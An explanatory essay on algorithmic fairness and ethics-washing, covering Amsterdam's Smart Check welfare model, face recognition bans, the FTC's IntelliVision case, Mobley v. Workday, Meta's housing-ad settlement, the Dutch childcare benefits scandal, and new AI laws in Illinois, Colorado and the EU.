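When the team tested the first model in May 2022, it found the bias against non-Dutch applicants and tried to remove it by reweighting the training data from 3,400 past investigations. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators had found errors in 60 of 100 non-Western applications and 40 of 100 Western ones. A model trained on these records would be more likely to flag applicants with traits that tend to go with a non-Western nationality. To correct this, the team can give each non-Western case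 a weight of 0.83 if it had errors and 1.25 if it didn't, and swap the weights for Western cases. Both groups then have an error rate of 50 per cent in the weighted data, so nationality no longer helps to predict errors.

This nearly closed the gap between nationalities in the city's tests. The team did not try to correct other biases, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

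The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in the spring and summer of 2023.

| Whom each process wrongly flagged more often | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model in tests | Reweighted model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Almost no difference | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The bias had returned in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model's main effect was to increase investigations, and that it was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Open Research Amsterdam gives a more favorable account, in which the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The city could not compare the two methods on the same applications, because the model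 had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher cut-off could have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, the rate for women would be 22 per cent higher, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven.

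The count of wrong flags also depended on city employees, who judged whether each flagged application needed investigating. The city admitted these judgements were subjective. If employees were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, more of the flags on those applicants would have counted as correct, and the model would have appeared biased against Dutch applicants.

### What the decision to stop left open

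Rutger Groot Wassink, responsible for social affairs on the city's executive, ended the pilot in late November 2023. His staff could not rule out that the model discriminated, though some wanted another year to work on it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Judging by its conduct, Amsterdam was not ethics-washing. It set a condition, tested whether the model met it, let journalists check the results and stopped when the model failed. However, the official entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, made a claim that the evidence no longer supported. It marks the model as out of use, but after its last update in September 2025 it still described the model as fairer and more effective than staff.

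The decision did not settle the Participation Council's main objection. Groot Wassink stopped because the model might be biased. If the pilot had found equal rates, the city would presumably have carried on, and recipients who thought scoring every applicant was disproportionate would have been no better off than in 2022.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the whole idea was wrong. He argued that correcting for nationality could leave migrant women worse off, that correcting for them could leave out migrant women in certain postcodes, and so on. The ethical AI consultant Jiahao Chen drew almost the opposite lesson, that fair systems take trial and error and that critics hold software to a higher standard than people. One small pilot isn't enough evidence to decide who is right. But the errors in Chen's approach would harm welfare applicants who hadn't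 agreed to take that risk.

Chen's claim about the caseworkers is better supported. The city went back to using them after the pilot, although its own analysis had found them biased too. It repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said the council had always thought the old process was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted less paperwork, less suspicion and benefits that kept up with the cost of living.

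### Reforms that shift power

André Gorz used the term "non-reformist reform" for a modest reform that gives people more power in the next dispute. For AI, this suggests asking what a measure lets affected people do that they could not do before, even if the institution objects. Removing age from Smart Check failed this test because the city could have put it back, but giving the Participation Council a veto would have passed.

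The test doesn't measure how much good a change does. When the hospital algorithm's designers made it predict illness as well as cost, patients gained no power over it, but the change could still bring sicker people extra care. A power can also be hollow, as it would be if a city granted a veto but decided for itself which projects were important enough to need consent. The best evidence that a power is real is that people have used it against the institution's wishes and the institution complied.

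### Refusal and bans

The Participation Council asked the city to stop, just as the civil rights coalition had asked courts to stop using risk scores. People who take this position believe some uses of AI are unjustifiable whatever the test results. McFadden and Alvarez (2024), in *Performative Ethics From Within the Ivory Tower*, give another reason to distrust improvements. People in power may make small concessions to stay in power. They contrast reform, which improves the world as it is, with abolition, which requires imagining a different one.

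Face recognition has the longest record of bans. More than a dozen American cities followed San Francisco in restricting its use by police or other public agencies, and Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Some governments, including Virginia's, have since loosened their restrictions. New Orleans banned police use in 2020, then allowed police to use it to investigate violent crimes in 2022. In 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that a private camera network had been sending the city's officers live alerts about wanted people.

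The European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places since February 2025, but countries can permit it for finding missing people, preventing attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. Police may search recorded footage with face recognition under looser conditions. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

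The strongest argument against banning a tool is that people will still make the same decisions without it, perhaps no more fairly, as Amsterdam's caseworkers illustrate. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that whether governments should give up algorithms for detecting fraud is "a difficult question", and suggests that it might be better to prevent the fraud in the first place. Supporters of a ban can reply that they never defended the caseworkers, and that one official's prejudice affects fewer people than a model that screens a whole city.

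Officials can weaken a ban by writing broad exceptions or by getting someone else to use the tool. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run at least five face searches since the city's ban. Records of such requests and counts of how often officials rely on each exception would show whether a ban is working. A company can also support a ban on something it doesn't sell.

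San Francisco's 2019 law banned city agencies from using facial recognition and required them to get the elected board's approval for other surveillance technology, which gave residents a chance to object publicly each time. The approval requirement meets Gorz's test better than the ban does. In 2024 voters weakened it by letting police try out new technology for up to a year before seeking approval.

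### Algorithmic reparation

Equal error rates would not have helped people whom Amsterdam had already investigated without cause. In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) argue that efforts to make algorithms fair have failed, and want to replace them with repair and redress, which they call algorithmic reparation. In a 2021 article with Michael Yang, they had criticised fairness research for "algorithmic idealism", meaning that it treats society as a meritocracy and tries to cancel out differences between groups. They wanted designers to start from the history that produced those differences, and to scrap a system where necessary.

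A reparative project in Amsterdam might have searched the old files for people the city had wrongly investigated, corrected their records and compensated them for delayed payments. De Zwart suggested something similar in spirit when he asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

It is harder to say who should bear the burden of a remedy. Suppose a hiring program adds points for applicants from a group that employers shut out for decades. The applicants they displace may also be poor and had no part in the exclusion. It would be fairer for the employers or the state to pay compensation, but that doesn't require an algorithm. In the United States, a public body that awarded points by race would also probably lose in court, since the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions in 2023. These problems are less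 serious where an institution has records of the specific people it harmed, as a welfare office often does.

Companies could easily call work they already do "reparative". Amsterdam gave past cases different weights to offset a bias, and a vendor could call that repair although nobody from those cases received anything. To check such a claim, a journalist could ask how many people the organisation had identified as harmed, what each of them got, who paid, and whether those people had any say in the terms. Money alone would not pass Gorz's test. A standing duty to find and compensate people might, because every future mistake would then cost the institution something.

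### Data justice and collective power

Data justice is a field of research that treats the collection and use of data as a matter of social inequality as well as privacy. Dencik (2025), in *‘Rescuing’ data justice*, argues that governments, companies and many campaigners in Europe have narrowed the idea by giving each person rights over their own data and by looking for remedies in the market, such as better software or a reputation for ethics that attracts customers. Both approaches overlook how the use of data affects groups. A welfare applicant can ask to see her own file, but she can't learn from it that the city investigates parents more often than other people.

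Dencik draws on the socialist criticism of relations in which one group exploits another, and on the feminist concern with whether people can take part as equals in the decisions that shape their lives. She concludes that people should confront data systems together, and that the answer may have nothing to do with data. Her examples include trade unions that have moved from seeking data rights to organising their members, and works councils, which represent a company's employees. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This arrangement counts as partnership on Arnstein's ladder and passes Gorz's test.

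The law gives works councils this power, and employees can also strike. Welfare recipients have no comparable leverage. The Participation Council was already a collective body, and it lost, so acting together is not enough. Groups also overlook some of their own members. In the late 1970s van der Vliet helped found Women on Welfare to draw attention to problems that women in particular faced in the welfare system. A person whose own group ignores her may need the individual rights that Dencik finds too narrow.

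Dencik warns that claims about justice can end up making the market for data look legitimate. An institution can also keep a collective body but start choosing its members itself. In January 2024, two months after the pilot ended, Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) says an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly. There is no evidence that Smart Check played any part in the decision.

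The city created a successor a year later. Under the old rules, the council nominated its own members, and the executive could appoint others only if the council failed to. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) let the executive choose all the first members and the chair, and remove a member for poor performance or "other weighty reasons". It barred anyone who had finished a term on the old council from joining the new one, with the stated aim of giving others a turn. The new council gets more help from city staff, but it can still only advise. Since October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) has also let the executive appoint people it considers to have relevant expertise, while reserving at least six of up to 12 seats for recipients or their organisations.

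None of this proves that the new council will be compliant, and a well-supported council may give better advice than a neglected one. Welfare recipients will learn more about the council when it first tells the city to stop a project.

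## Duties that outsiders can enforce

Amsterdam's welfare recipients could tell the city to stop, but they couldn't force it to, as a court could have. Many critics of ethics-washing conclude that an organisation's promises about AI are worth little unless an outsider can compel it to keep them.

### The argument for compulsion

Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019) argue in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* that the first company into a digital market can often keep it, because a service such as an online map becomes more useful as more people use it. A company that delays a launch to repair an unfair product may lose that market. Its managers are therefore most tempted to break a promise when keeping it would matter most. This is plausible as a general rule, although Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows that some managers resist the temptation.

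The argument also depends on voluntary codes being too weak to counter this pressure. Van Maanen mentions a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on software engineers' behavior. Such an experiment can't measure what years of company policy might do, and self-regulation has sometimes worked. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators policed each other effectively because they expected to share the consequences of another accident. AI vendors have less reason to do this, since a scandal over one company's hiring software may send customers to its rivals.

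Bad publicity is another possible substitute for law. The companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their products without a court order, so publicity can be enough, at least when the repair is cheap and the company can keep selling the product.

The last premise is that an outsider with legal powers will find violations and make them cost more than they save. Suppose a vendor can save $2 million by leaving a fault alone and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $40 million to make the repair financially worthwhile. New York's hiring law, with its small fines and few inspections, falls far short of that. The argument gives good reasons to want enforcement but doesn't show that passing a law will provide it.

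### Human rights as the standard

Yeung and colleagues propose international human rights law as the standard to enforce, because companies can define "AI ethics" however they like. Human rights law has agreed texts and decades of court rulings. It also has a method for settling conflicts, which most ethics codes lack. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may restrict many rights only if the law provides for it, the purpose is on a short list, and the restriction goes no further than necessary. An official who applied this test to a fraud model would have to ask whether finding a few dishonest applicants justifies scoring everyone, which no fairness metric requires.

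Yeung and colleagues want the law to make developers of high-risk systems consult the people affected, test the systems throughout their use and keep records. If the risk to people's rights were too high, the developer would have to redesign the product or the business model. An independent regulator could investigate and impose penalties.

The Swiss ethicist Peter Kirchschläger made a similar case in November 2026. In an interview reported in Kathpress' *Ethiker Kirchschläger*, he said that technology companies' ethical promises did not stand up to scrutiny, and called for a United Nations agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would set rules, check compliance and punish violations. His earlier proposal, *An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA*, includes useful questions for judging any scheme to govern AI: would companies have to change anything, and would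 the scheme enable anyone to stop a violation or hold the violator accountable?

The nuclear agency itself would do only moderately well on those questions. Its inspectors can report a country to the UN Security Council, but governments decide on any sanctions. Uranium is also much easier to track than software.

Others object to relying on human rights at all, because they consider these rights too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract. Smuha's *Beyond a Human Rights–Based Approach to AI Governance* argues that these complaints can be answered. A more practical difficulty is that human rights treaties mainly bind governments. A rejected job applicant can't take a software company to the European Court of Human Rights, so she needs a national law that applies to the company.

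### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

The simplest such law forbids lying to customers. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused IntelliVision, a Californian company that sells face recognition software, of claiming without evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. According to the FTC, tests by NIST had found that the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC said the company had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them.

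IntelliVision settled, and the order became final in January 2025. It bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across groups, and requires it to back any claim about either with competent testing. The company paid no fine, but could face one for each later violation.

The FTC's case against IntelliVision is close to a legal ban on ethics-washing. The FTC compared the company's claim with the evidence and did not have to prove what its managers had intended. But IntelliVision could comply by deleting the claim without changing the software. The FTC would have had a much weaker case against a rival that had promised only to "care about fairness".

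Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, supported the case but cautioned that unequal error rates do not always amount to bias. He became chairman a few weeks later. A change of government can also undo enforcement. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, after the White House had told it to review orders that might burden AI.

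### Mobley v. Workday

People who can sue for themselves depend less on an agency's priorities. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and every one rejected him. Some rejections arrived within hours, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Mobley sued Workday in February 2023.

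American employment law mainly targets employers, and Workday says its customers make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the suit against Workday go ahead on the theory that it had acted as the employers' "agent", as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. She rejected the claim that Workday had meant to discriminate. The remaining claims concern disparate impact, which does not require intent.

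| Date | Ruling | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Applicants over 40 may join a nationwide group claim, at least for now | Applicants |
| March 2026 | Job applicants, and not only employees, may bring disparate impact claims over age | Applicants |
| May 2026 | Workday need not hand over the results of its bias tests | Workday |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law may proceed, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from there | Applicants |
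| July 2026 | Workday may not appeal early against the age ruling | Applicants |

The June ruling goes furthest in making vendors responsible. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf can be directly liable under California law for its own part in the process, even if nobody has shown that the employer is liable.

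The ruling on bias tests is a setback for anyone hoping that lawsuits will expose ethics-washing. A Workday spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that the company "rigorously" tests its products under its responsible AI programme to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The applicants asked for the test data, but a magistrate judge refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. She also ruled that Workday did not lose this legal protection by mentioning the tests publicly. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to put their bias testing under lawyers too. A vendor can then advertise that it tests for bias while withholding the results from people who say the product harmed them.

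The applicants have also struggled to get data from elsewhere. Workday did not have to produce its customers' records, and some customers told the applicants to ask Workday. The applicants' lawyers are partly to blame. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a federal judge said in January 2026 that evidence indicated the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

In September 2026 the applicants asked to turn the rest of the case into a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of these people. It also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature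 and from nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds. Employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, so more than nine in ten applications failed. Almost anyone who applied widely would report rejections from both kinds of employer, even if the software made rejection considerably more likely. Workday's criticism of the applicants' expert is stronger. The expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

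The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the case has continued even though President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. A president cannot impose that order on private citizens who have a right to sue.

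### Meta's housing adverts

Most such cases end in a settlement, so the terms matter more than the verdict. In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in how Facebook showed housing adverts, and settled with it the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, which equalled about half a minute of its revenue that year. It also had to stop using one targeting tool for housing adverts and change how it delivered them.

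When someone opens Facebook, the company holds an automatic auction to decide which advert to show. The result depends on each advertiser's bid, the advert's quality and the estimated chance that this person will respond. If the estimates are higher for men, a housing advert may go mostly to men even if the landlord wanted to reach everyone.

Meta responded with the Variance Reduction System, which it began using for housing adverts in January 2023. Once enough people have seen an advert, the system compares their mix of sex and estimated race with that of everyone the landlord chose to reach. It estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. If the two mixes don't match, it raises or lowers the advert's chance of winning later auctions, then measures again.

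If half of the people a landlord wants to reach are women, but women account for only 35 per cent of the times Facebook shows the advert, the "variance" is 15 percentage points. The settlement required Meta to reduce this gap to 10 points or less by sex for 91.7 per cent of the adverts covered, and by estimated race for 81 per cent. An outside reviewer checked the figures and reported that Meta was meeting its targets. Meta also extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit.

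Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside in 2025 by buying adverts, and confirmed that it reduced variance. They also showed that the settlement guaranteed little, because it counts the number of times Facebook shows an advert, not the number of people who see it. Facebook could show an advert once each to 500 men and five times each to 100 women, and the variance would be zero. It could also close a gap by showing the advert to fewer men. In the tests, the system raised the cost of reaching each person, so a landlord with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers built a simpler alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, which suggests the extra cost was avoidable.

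Through the settlement, the government compelled Meta to change its product, which no ethics board had done. But the lawyers had reduced access to housing to a ratio, which Meta could meet without making it easier for anyone to find a home. The court's power to enforce the targets was due to end with the settlement in June 2026.

### The Dutch families who could appeal

Individual rights to an explanation and an appeal do not depend on choosing the correct ratio. But a right to appeal may not protect people in practice. Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had that right, and for years it did them little good.

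From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a model to pick benefit claims for checking. Not having Dutch nationality raised a person's risk score. The official who received a high-scoring file was not told why the model had selected it, so could not have explained the selection to the family. The office then often stopped payments and asked for documents without saying what was missing.

Much of the harm came from a rule unrelated to software. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare. If a family had received €10,000 in benefits but couldn't prove that it had paid the last €300 of its own share, the tax office could demand the full €10,000 back. It also refused payment plans to many parents whom it accused of acting deliberately, and some lost their homes.

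Parents could object to the tax office and then go to court. But until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule, so even a judge who believed everything a family said would have had to make it repay. The families eventually got results through a persistent lawyer, two news organisations, a few members of parliament and a parliamentary inquiry. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised each wronged family at least €30,000. The data protection authority also fined the tax office €2.75 million for discriminatory use of nationality data, but one part of the state was paying another.

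An appeal is therefore effective only if people learn the real reason for a decision, the body that hears them has the power to reverse it, and they can survive financially while they wait. Kirchschläger calls explainability a condition of legal protection, and an honest explanation would probably have helped here. A letter telling parents that their nationality had raised their score would have exposed the discrimination at once, though it would not have changed the repayment rule.

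### Illinois, Colorado and the European Union

Newer laws try to establish duties before a scandal, and legislators have repeatedly weakened or delayed them.

| | Position in late 2026 | Main duty beyond documents | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois** | In force since January 2026; detailed rules on notices postponed in June | Employers must not use AI that has a discriminatory effect | The state's human rights department, and affected people through the courts |
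| **Colorado** | 2024 law replaced before it took effect; the new one starts in January 2027 | People who are refused something important can correct their data and ask for human review | The state attorney general |
| **European Union** | Main duties for high-risk systems postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 | Providers must control risks and allow human oversight; affected people can ask for an explanation | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |

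Illinois imposes the simplest duty. Cunningham and Witt explain that it bans employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whatever they intended, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group. An employer can't comply by filing a report. The law also requires employers to give notice of their AI use, but the state hasn't yet settled how and when they must do so.

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk management programmes and assess their systems every year. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new law greatly reduces companies' duties by dropping the general duty of care and the yearly assessments. It keeps notices, explanations and the right to ask a person to reconsider a decision, all of which a rejected applicant can use.

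The European Union's AI Act treats hiring software and many systems for deciding on benefits as high-risk. Its duties are broader than the American ones, but vendors of hiring software will generally assess their own compliance before putting a product on the market. Public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but most private employers need not. In May 2026, the EU's member states and Parliament agreed to delay the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. For AI built into products such as machinery, the duties will start in August 2028.

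Illinois law, as written, does best on Kirchschläger's questions. It sets a prohibition for companies and gives people harmed by violations a way to hold them accountable. But those people must first find out that an AI system was involved, and the postponed rules were meant to help them do so.

### People on the inside

Outsiders can seldom enforce a duty without information from insiders. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax office, wrote a memo advising that the office had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them. She had raised the problem through the proper channels, but her superiors did not follow the advice, and outsiders did not know about the memo until it became public in 2020.

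Whistleblower laws make it safer to report wrongdoing. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower protections have covered people who report violations of the AI Act. A 2025 California law protects some employees of leading AI developers, but mainly when they report catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people. Someone who discovers that a hiring model rejects older applicants would have to rely on California's general protections for employees who report illegal conduct. Most whistleblower laws offer little help when the conduct is unjust but legal, which is true of many practices that campaigners object to.

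Employees can also pressure a company collectively. In November 2018 about 20,000 Google workers walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. One of their demands was an end to forced arbitration, which made employees take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Google ended it for harassment claims within days and for all employee disputes the following year. This was a real gain by Gorz's test, because workers could use the right to sue in later disputes unrelated to the walkout.

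The effect of pressure from employees depends on how badly the company needs them. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against its cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. Employees also choose their own causes, and highly paid engineers may care deeply about weapons but never hear from the applicants their company's software rejects.

### Objections to relying on law

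How well a duty works depends on the body that enforces it. In a March report, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner called for oversight authorities to have enough funding to match the technical scale of AI (Council of Europe, 2026). A regulator that cannot test a model must rely mostly on what the vendor sends, and vendors will learn what kind of document satisfies it. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems involve records and assessments, so they are especially open to the legal endogeneity that Edelman described.

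Legislators can reduce this risk by regulating results, as Illinois did, or by giving affected people rights they can use themselves. But legislators often cut those provisions first. Earlier versions of Connecticut's new law would have made employers explain the main reasons for an adverse decision and tell people about their right to opt out of having their data processed. Cunningham and Witt note that the final version requires neither.

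Companies also object to the cost. A large vendor can spread the expense of lawyers and testing over thousands of customers, while a start-up with a fairer product may not be able to afford them. This is a good reason to match the burden to the risk, as Yeung and colleagues propose, but a weaker reason to have no duties, because the people harmed by a faulty system already bear its cost, as parents did in the Netherlands.

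The hardest objection to answer is that law can enforce the same narrow idea of justice that companies prefer. Narayanan observes that automated hiring already gives employers a legal defence. Even if Mobley wins, the court will rule on whether Workday's software disadvantaged people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability, not on whether it can identify a good employee. Colorado's right to human review is broader in this respect, because a rejected applicant can ask for a review without showing that her group did worse than another.
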